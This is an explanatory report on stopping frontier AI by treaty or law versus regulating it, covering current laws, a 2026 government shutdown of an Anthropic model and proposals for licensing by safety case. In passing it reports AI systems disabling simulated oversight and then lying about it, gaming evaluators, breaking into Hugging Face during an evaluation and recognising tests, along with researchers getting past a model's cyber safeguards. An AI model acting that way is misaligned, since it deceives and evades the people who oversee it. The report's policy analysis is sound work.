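# Stopping AI by treaty or law: whether it could work, and how it compares with ordinary regulation

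## What does "stopping AI" mean, and how does it differ from regulating it?

"Stopping AI" refers to a range of proposals for governments to forbid anyone to develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a set limit. The ban would hold until governments lifted it, even if a new system passed every test. Ordinary regulation lets companies keep building stronger systems if they disclose certain facts, run tests, submit to audits, hold a licence or pay for the harm they cause. The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Hardly anyone wants to ban specialised tools such as spam filters or route planners.

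### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training that set the weights. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Running the finished model (inference) also takes chips, and newer models need more of them because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A model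 with a memory and access to tools such as a web browser can act as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision.

AI progress comes from computing power ("compute"), better algorithms and more data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by about ten to thirty each year. Datasets have grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year.

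The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 of them about a month. Installations of that size fill large buildings and use as much power as a small city. Chips are the input that governments can most easily find, count and withhold, because they can't be copied freely like code and data. They are also scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies chip production as a binding constraint on the expansion of AI computing. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. The United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI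 supercomputers, and China 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

### Why some experts fear losing control

Training rewards an AI system's behaviour, but does not give the system a purpose that engineers can inspect and check. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers any better.

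Such errors are a nuisance in weak systems, but the fear is about much stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it enough access to do harm. Some of this behavior has appeared in laboratory experiments, where models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

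Experts disagree widely about how likely the full scenario is. Some consider human extinction plausible; others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some industry leaders share the worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged existing systems too weak to escape control. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The same month the United Nations panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

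*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, finds that the triggers of an AI catastrophe are not well enough understood. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds fixed in advance, and keeping the ability to shut systems down. Those who want a stop agree that the triggers are poorly understood, but conclude that nobody should build systems that could cause such a catastrophe until that changes.

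### A scale of government intervention

Governments could intervene in at least six ways, running from the mildest to the most drastic.

1. Disclosure. Companies must publish how they manage risk, but may build what they like. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires transparency about safety protocols and sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.
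2. Mandatory tests. A US Senate bill of 2025, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with a government testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.
3. Licensing. An official must approve a model before work on it, or its release, can proceed. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their US bill, appear to intend something of this kind for systems short of superintelligence: a federal agency with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
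4. A cap on training compute. No one may carry out a run above a fixed size, say 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI once floated a gentler relative of this idea, in a passage that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023): the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.
5. A halt to all frontier development. The signatories of that 2023 letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium on training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, if the laboratories would not quickly pause by themselves.
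6. Removal of the chips and factories. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, favours a treaty that would dismantle the supply chain for AI computing.

Each step is stricter than the one above it, but a more useful way to distinguish regulating from stopping is to ask whether a developer can earn permission by meeting a standard. A company can do so under disclosure, testing and licensing rules if it does the required work and produces the evidence. Evidence about a particular model makes no difference under a compute cap, a halt or the removal of chips. A cap may look like a technical standard because it allows smaller runs, but it is a stop for any run above the limit.

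Regulating AI and stopping it can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when a standard is so high that nobody can meet it. The 2023 letter called for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If a licensing law required proof of that, and the United Nations panel is right about the state of the science, the licensing office would have to refuse every applicant who wanted to build a highly autonomous system, and the law would work as a stop. However, a company that found a way to prove its system safe could apply for a license immediately, whereas under a true stop it would first have to persuade governments to change the rule.

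Other schemes would stop only some AI activities. Governments could forbid all further training but let people keep using a list of existing models. Krueger, who sees stopping as a form of regulation, considers this essentially a stop. Governments could also act against individual models. Under the bill described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model that officials consider too dangerous, but the company could still build another.

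### Four proposals that go by the same name

In a voluntary pause, companies choose to stop. Several have promised to do so if their systems become more capable than their safeguards can handle. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development", and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and a company that keeps its promise loses ground to any rival that doesn't.

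A national ban takes the decision whether to stop away from companies. It binds every developer in one country, enforced by prison terms if necessary, but not developers elsewhere. An international halt binds developers in all the countries that join. It can ease the fear of losing to a foreign rival, but only if each government has good reason to believe the others are complying.

A ban on superintelligence alone is narrower in a different way, since it applies to one kind of system. It could be a national law or a treaty. Chatbots, medical software and even improved versions of today's models could remain legal, depending on how the ban defines superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Sanders and Casar's broader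 definition covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might read that wording to cover products now on sale, since some frontier systems already equal or beat human scores on particular kinds of test, as the World Internet Conference group notes.

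A ban on superintelligence is also hard to time, because developers find out what a model can do largely by training it. Bengio and colleagues stress that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific ability will emerge. A ban that took effect only on proof of superintelligence might therefore come too late, so its drafters have reason to add limits on something they can measure before training, usually compute. With those limits, a ban that was meant to leave other AI free begins to resemble a general cap on frontier training.

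### From open letters to bills

In an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March 2023, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. It was meant to give developers and outside experts time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted ordinary regulation: new authorities, oversight of large pools of computing power, auditing, certification and liability for harm. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explains that the pause did not extend to all AI research or to products already on the market. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

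The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no six-month limit. The prohibition would stay in force until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. About 65,000 people signed within weeks, and the institute's count has since passed 134,000.

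Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But a company cannot meet either condition just by submitting good safety evidence for its own model, because scientists at large and the public must first be persuaded. Judged by whether a developer can earn permission, the statement therefore describes a stop, with terms for ending it. Many Americans seem to want both a stop and regulation. In a poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 73% supported robust regulation and 64% opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, so at least 37% must have held both views. The institute was campaigning on the issue as well as polling on it, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with care.

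In 2026 legislators took up the demand. On 25 March Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The draft quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The Sanders–Casar bill followed in September, but its text had not been published when Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) appeared. In Britain the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, although bills of its type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Researchers have meanwhile begun to write out what a treaty would have to contain.

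### Four tests of whether a stop is realistic

People who call stopping AI unrealistic may have any of four objections in mind, and answering one does little to answer the others.

A national ban needs a majority in one legislature, but an international halt needs the agreement of at least the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the leading supercomputing power. Each would have to prefer both countries stopping to a race it might win.

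To verify a stop on AI, governments would have to know where the chips are and what their owners do with them, well enough to catch a serious violation in time to respond.

A stop on AI may not last. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so a limit that is safe in one year may be too loose a few years later. Governments also change, and a party that withdraws may need only months to build the banned system.

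Stopping AI would mean giving up medicines, scientific results and income, and might create dangers of its own. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one, and on how much of the risk ordinary regulation would remove.

A proposal that does well on one test tends to do worse on another. A ban on superintelligence alone gives up the least and is probably the easiest to sign, but inspectors would have to judge the abilities of a system that does not exist yet. Dismantling chip factories would be easier to inspect because the sites are large and conspicuous, but it would mean giving up far more. Licensing faces the same four tests, since a government that makes its own companies prove their models safe still has to consider what foreign laboratories are doing and whether the proof is sound.

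## What does ordinary regulation require of AI developers, and how far could it be tightened?

No major jurisdiction requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model. As of December 2026, the main laws on the most capable models require developers to assess dangers, disclose how they address them and report accidents. EU officials can order a model off the European market, and Chinese officials can block its release to the public in China. The United States has no federal statute written specifically for frontier models, but the government took one offline by other means in June 2026.

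### The laws on the books

| Law | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Can officials block training? | Can officials block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or designation by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No | No |
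| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | No |
| China, generative AI measures | Any service for the public; no compute threshold | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws, or suspension of the service | No | Yes, by refusing registration |

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, partly by attacking its safeguards, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and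 protect the model from theft. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk in advance and promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds them.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025, in its digital omnibus package, mainly concern the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission can now demand access to a model, require fixes, and restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

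California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting such risks, including those from models it uses only in-house. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. But developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so a lax framework is legal as long as the company publishes and follows it. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the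 leading laboratories.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the fines.

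China controls release more tightly than either state, but for different reasons. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, and much less concerns loss of control. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size without this regulator's approval.

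President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so pre-emption, the replacement of state rules by federal ones, depends on Congress or the courts. The proposed Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The bill could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and its own testing regime for frontier models would be voluntary.

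### How Washington took a model offline in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon got round those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

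The government learned of this, and on Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

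Lutnick relied on export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited one provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, and another on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's employees in the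 United States. Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, according to the firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

It is doubtful that export law covers remote use of Fable. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind is not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that authority today. The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable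 an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the export rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Three days later Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier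 access to its strongest models, faster warnings about failed safeguards and computing power for testing.

The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that every one could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no technical finding that would let outsiders judge. Some suspected that officials were singling the company out, because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk in February.

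The episode shows that a government can halt a model quickly. A leading product disappeared worldwide within hours, without a new statute, a court order or a review by other agencies. A Commerce official told Congress that no such review was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported. However, the order did not forbid Anthropic to train a successor. Nor did it strictly require a shutdown, since a company able to verify nationality could have continued to serve Americans. Export law is about foreigners, so it would be a poor tool against a laboratory whose model is dangerous to its own country or escapes from its own servers.

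The order also gave Anthropic no standard to meet. The company could not know beforehand what level of safeguard would satisfy the department, and other developers could not tell whether they might face a similar order. Members of the House raised the consequences for the wider industry in a letter of 18 June released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it argued that this power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had covered an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

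### Bills that would give officials a clear power to block

Several proposals in Congress would supply such a statute. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House "kill switch" bill in July. It would at first cover companies that earn at least $500 million from the relevant technology and models that cost more than $100 million in compute. Companies would have to report incidents, preserve records and keep technical control of the models they deploy, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. That last duty would be hard to meet for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded to their own machines.

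In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same draft would override state AI laws. Under this bargain, which is at the centre of the federal debate, companies would get one set of rules instead of fifty but accept a regulator with more power than any state has claimed. If Congress overrode state laws without creating the power to block models, the most capable American models would face weaker rules than they do now.

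A bill's effect also depends on when officials may act. In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics called it autocratic and accused the company of deciding how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). An imminence test is workable for a product already in use, where officials can point to an attack or a broken safeguard, but it is a poor test for training, because nobody can show that a model that does not exist yet is about to cause a disaster.

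### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei's proposals grew stricter over the year. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, built on the state laws. Developers would publish reports on their overall risk as well as on single models, and would hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, they would publish the risk reports at least every six months and report serious security incidents to the federal agency within 15 days. A developer that picks its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, so Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. It also wanted to replace compute thresholds, which will become looser as algorithms improve, with thresholds based on what a model can do.

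In September Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and on 30 November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as employees. They could see a model months before its release, when an ordinary auditor would have to rely on the company's account of how it behaves. The government could also block a training run that looked too risky, which no law in the table above allows.

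The speed limit addresses a danger that release rules don't cover. Laboratories use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If each generation speeds up work on its successor, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them, and this could happen inside one company before the public sees a product. Amodei would therefore make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next, so that evaluators could look for sabotage or hidden flaws. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry.

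How much this would slow a laboratory depends on details that Congress would have to settle. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about half its time as the newest model, but the company could keep using the previous model for that research. The law would also need to define "much stronger", or developers could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps.

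Amodei presents this plan as an alternative to a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Most of the plan is ordinary regulation in the sense that a developer with good evidence may proceed. But if no test result can shorten the waiting period, that part of the plan is a very brief halt to one use of one model. A legislature that accepted 90 days could later choose a longer period without needing a new kind of law.

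### What two British committees want

Britain has one of the world's best-regarded government testing bodies for AI, the AI Security Institute, but no statute on frontier AI. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. No law requires them to grant that access, disclose incidents or accept the institute's judgment about a danger.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, identifies ten gaps in the British system. Officials lack a legal right to examine models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also finds too little control over training and over companies' internal use of models before release, the same gap that Amodei's speed limit is meant to address. It makes recommendations on each gap and calls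 for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Irreversible release has a separate heading because a regulator can halt a hosted service but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Two months earlier the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the sponsor of the ControlAI bill, but *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals largely with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy when an automated decision harms someone. A regulator set up for those purposes would need quite different staff to judge whether a model could escape control.

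Neither committee can bind the government. A British regulator would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. It could keep a model out of British offices and hospitals and set conditions for any company selling there, but it could not prevent a training run in Texas or Hangzhou.

### How licensing by safety case would work

The strictest form of ordinary regulation would require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model, and to prove first that it is safe enough. Developers would usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and nuclear operators write them too. No country yet requires one for training or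 releasing a frontier model.

1. The government decides how much risk is acceptable. It might set a maximum probability that a model helps someone to kill many people, or that it escapes its developer's control. The business committee argues that such decisions must rest with ministers answerable to Parliament, and lists the lack of defined thresholds first among its ten gaps. They are hard to write while experts still disagree about the risks, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs.

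2. The developer writes the case. It begins with a main claim, for example that releasing this model to the public keeps the risk below the threshold, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer may argue that the model is too weak to do the harm. If it is not too weak, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it.

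3. Independent evaluators try to break the argument. They need access to the model as well as to the paperwork, because a test that the developer designed may miss whatever the developer failed to imagine.

4. The regulator's own experts weigh the case and the criticism. They can approve the model, approve it with conditions such as a restricted list of customers, ask for more evidence or refuse. The burden of proof is on the developer, so when the evidence is inconclusive the answer is no.

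5. The developer keeps the case up to date. A licence covers a particular model in a particular use, and a serious incident or a new way round the safeguards reopens the question. The regulator can suspend the licence while the developer looks for a remedy.

Fable 5 shows how the process might work. Anthropic could not have claimed that the underlying model was too weak to be dangerous, because Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The case for a public release would have depended on the safeguards. Amazon's discovery would have counted as evidence against one of the smaller claims, and the regulator would have had to decide how much it mattered. Anthropic has since proposed four questions for judging such failures: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to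 use, and how easily others could find it. A technique scores low on the first question if much weaker models can produce the same demonstration. With agreed answers to such questions, officials might have asked for a better classifier and left the model online while Anthropic built it, or suspended the model and explained why, and in either case Anthropic would have known what to fix.

The effect of refusing a licence depends on whether the regulator does so before training or before release. If it refuses before release, the developer still has the finished model and can restrict it, add safeguards and apply again. Meanwhile, the model could be stolen or used carelessly within the company, so a licensing law would need rules for storing and using models that have been refused. Refusing before training is safer because the dangerous model is never built, but the evidence at that stage is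 much thinner, since the developer can only extrapolate from smaller models. A strict regulator would therefore reject many harmless projects, while a lenient one would approve projects based on guesswork.

A licensing scheme can also include outright bans. ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence for models above certain compute thresholds, and a ban on particular abilities, including unauthorised self-copying and autonomous self-improvement. Under this scheme, a developer could get a licence for a powerful model, but not for one that improves itself without human direction, whatever safety case the developer made.

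All of this assumes that developers can produce evidence good enough to justify approval, which many advocates of a stop deny. An offshore operator can draw on decades of accident records and well-understood physics, but a frontier developer has neither, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. If the advocates are right, no developer could get a licence under a strict law, so the law would amount to a stop.

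### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes a regulator that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. His suspicion, an old one in economics, is that established companies ask for expensive rules because they can afford them and new competitors can't. Anthropic already employs large safety teams and works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would a newcomer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company.

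A revenue threshold partly answers this. A start-up with $20 million in sales would have no obligations under a law that starts at $500 million. An article in Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. They may have a point, because a large customer can demand the same paperwork from a small supplier, and a company that hopes to grow has to plan for crossing the threshold. Amodei's speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most tightly bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give those behind a chance to catch up.

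Capture could also happen less visibly, through expertise. The people best able to judge a safety case mostly work for the companies that would write one, or could earn far more by joining them. A regulator short of skilled staff tends to rely on the applicant's own tests, and then on the applicant's interpretation of the results. The Great American AI Act would raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, to $100 million a year, the same amount that a single model's compute must cost before the Lieu–Moran bill applies to it.

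Civil libertarians object to the blocking power. The Cato Institute warns that one official could block an entire model, and wants tighter limits on executive powers that could be used against speech the government dislikes. The June order illustrates the concern, since one cabinet secretary acted by private letter against a company already in dispute with the administration. A statute could require published reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. Each of these would protect developers from arbitrary treatment, but a court that can suspend a refusal within days can also let a dangerous training run go ahead. Judges would also have no better evidence about the model than the regulator had.

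## Why do some argue that stopping is easier than regulating?

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, David Krueger argues that a halt is the easier way to reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level, because governments could check and enforce it more reliably than an agreement that lets some frontier development continue. Many people who reject a halt assume instead that strict licensing, which looks more moderate, would also be easier.

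Krueger uses "stopping" to mean a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI computing, not a six-month pause or a national ban. He uses "easier" to mean that the technical obstacles are smaller and the parties have less incentive to cheat. He leaves out politics because he wants people to work out what should happen before they try to achieve it politically.

Krueger is impatient with people who offer mandatory safety tests as a substitute for stopping. He writes that such tests would presumably be meant to stop developers from building AI that can't pass them, so it makes little sense to support the tests while ruling out a stop. But a failed test can also lead a developer to fix the product, as Amazon's discovery led Anthropic to build a better classifier for Fable 5. Krueger is still right about failures that nobody knows how to fix, and loss of control may well produce such failures.

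### The argument step by step

Krueger's reasoning comes down to five steps.

1. Governments cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level without international cooperation, and the main obstacle to cooperation is competition between the United States and China.
2. An agreement between the two will be stable only if each is confident that the other isn't secretly building very powerful AI.
3. If the agreement allows some AI development, the parties must keep track of the world's AI chips, agree which computations the chips may perform, agree on safety tests for new systems, and be ready to react within months or even days if someone defects.
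4. If the agreement removes the chips and the factories that make them, most of this work disappears or becomes much easier.
5. A halt is therefore easier to monitor and enforce than regulated development, and less likely to fail.

He concludes that anyone who thinks AI calls for international governance has only three coherent positions to choose from:

- No international regulation can slow AI development appreciably, or slow its use in important fields such as industry and the armed forces.
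- A halt is feasible and would bring the risk down far enough, but subtler rules would do the same and sacrifice fewer of the benefits.
- Nothing short of a halt would bring the risk down far enough.

Krueger thinks stopping AI is probably the only way, though he says he isn't sure. He deliberately leaves out an opinion he often hears, that stopping AI is too hard and governments should therefore regulate it differently. He reasons that if inspectors could not confirm that a country has no AI chips, they would be even less able to confirm that its chips perform only permitted computations.

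### Is rivalry with China the main obstacle?

Krueger's first two steps depend on his belief that researchers may yet learn to control very powerful AI, in which case the winner of a race could gain control over the future. That possibility gives each government a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. If both governments were sure that nobody could control such a system, neither would gain by building one in secret, and an agreement would need much less policing. Ron Bodkin, who wants governments to require safety cases, hopes to bring them closer to that view. He writes in a comment on Krueger's essay that both countries can be convinced that "unsafe AI isn't a win for anyone."

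Bodkin also thinks the United States is driving the race almost alone. He attributes Chinese progress mostly to the much larger sums that American laboratories spend, partly because their orders built up the companies that sell training data and practice environments for AI systems. The large American lead in computing power is consistent with this. If Bodkin is right, an American law that slowed American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, and could reduce part of the risk without a treaty.

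That would provide time, but a laboratory that copies the leader today may later be able to advance without it, and a slower leader is easier to overtake. The longer American restraint lasted, the more the US government would want to know what Chinese laboratories were doing. Krueger's starting point is therefore weaker for the next year or two than for the next ten.

### What inspectors would no longer have to do

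On Krueger's account, the work of enforcement would differ as follows under three kinds of agreement.

| Task | Licensed development continues | Training stops, existing models stay in use | Chips and factories go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Constant, as factories make more | Constant, unless production stops too | One large search, then a watch for hidden stocks and new factories |
| Agreeing which computations to allow | Yes, with regular revisions | Yes, once | Largely unnecessary |
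| Agreeing on safety tests | Yes, for new models | Not while the halt lasts | Not while the halt lasts |
| Warning after a defection | Months for new training, perhaps days or less for misuse of an existing model | The same | Probably years |

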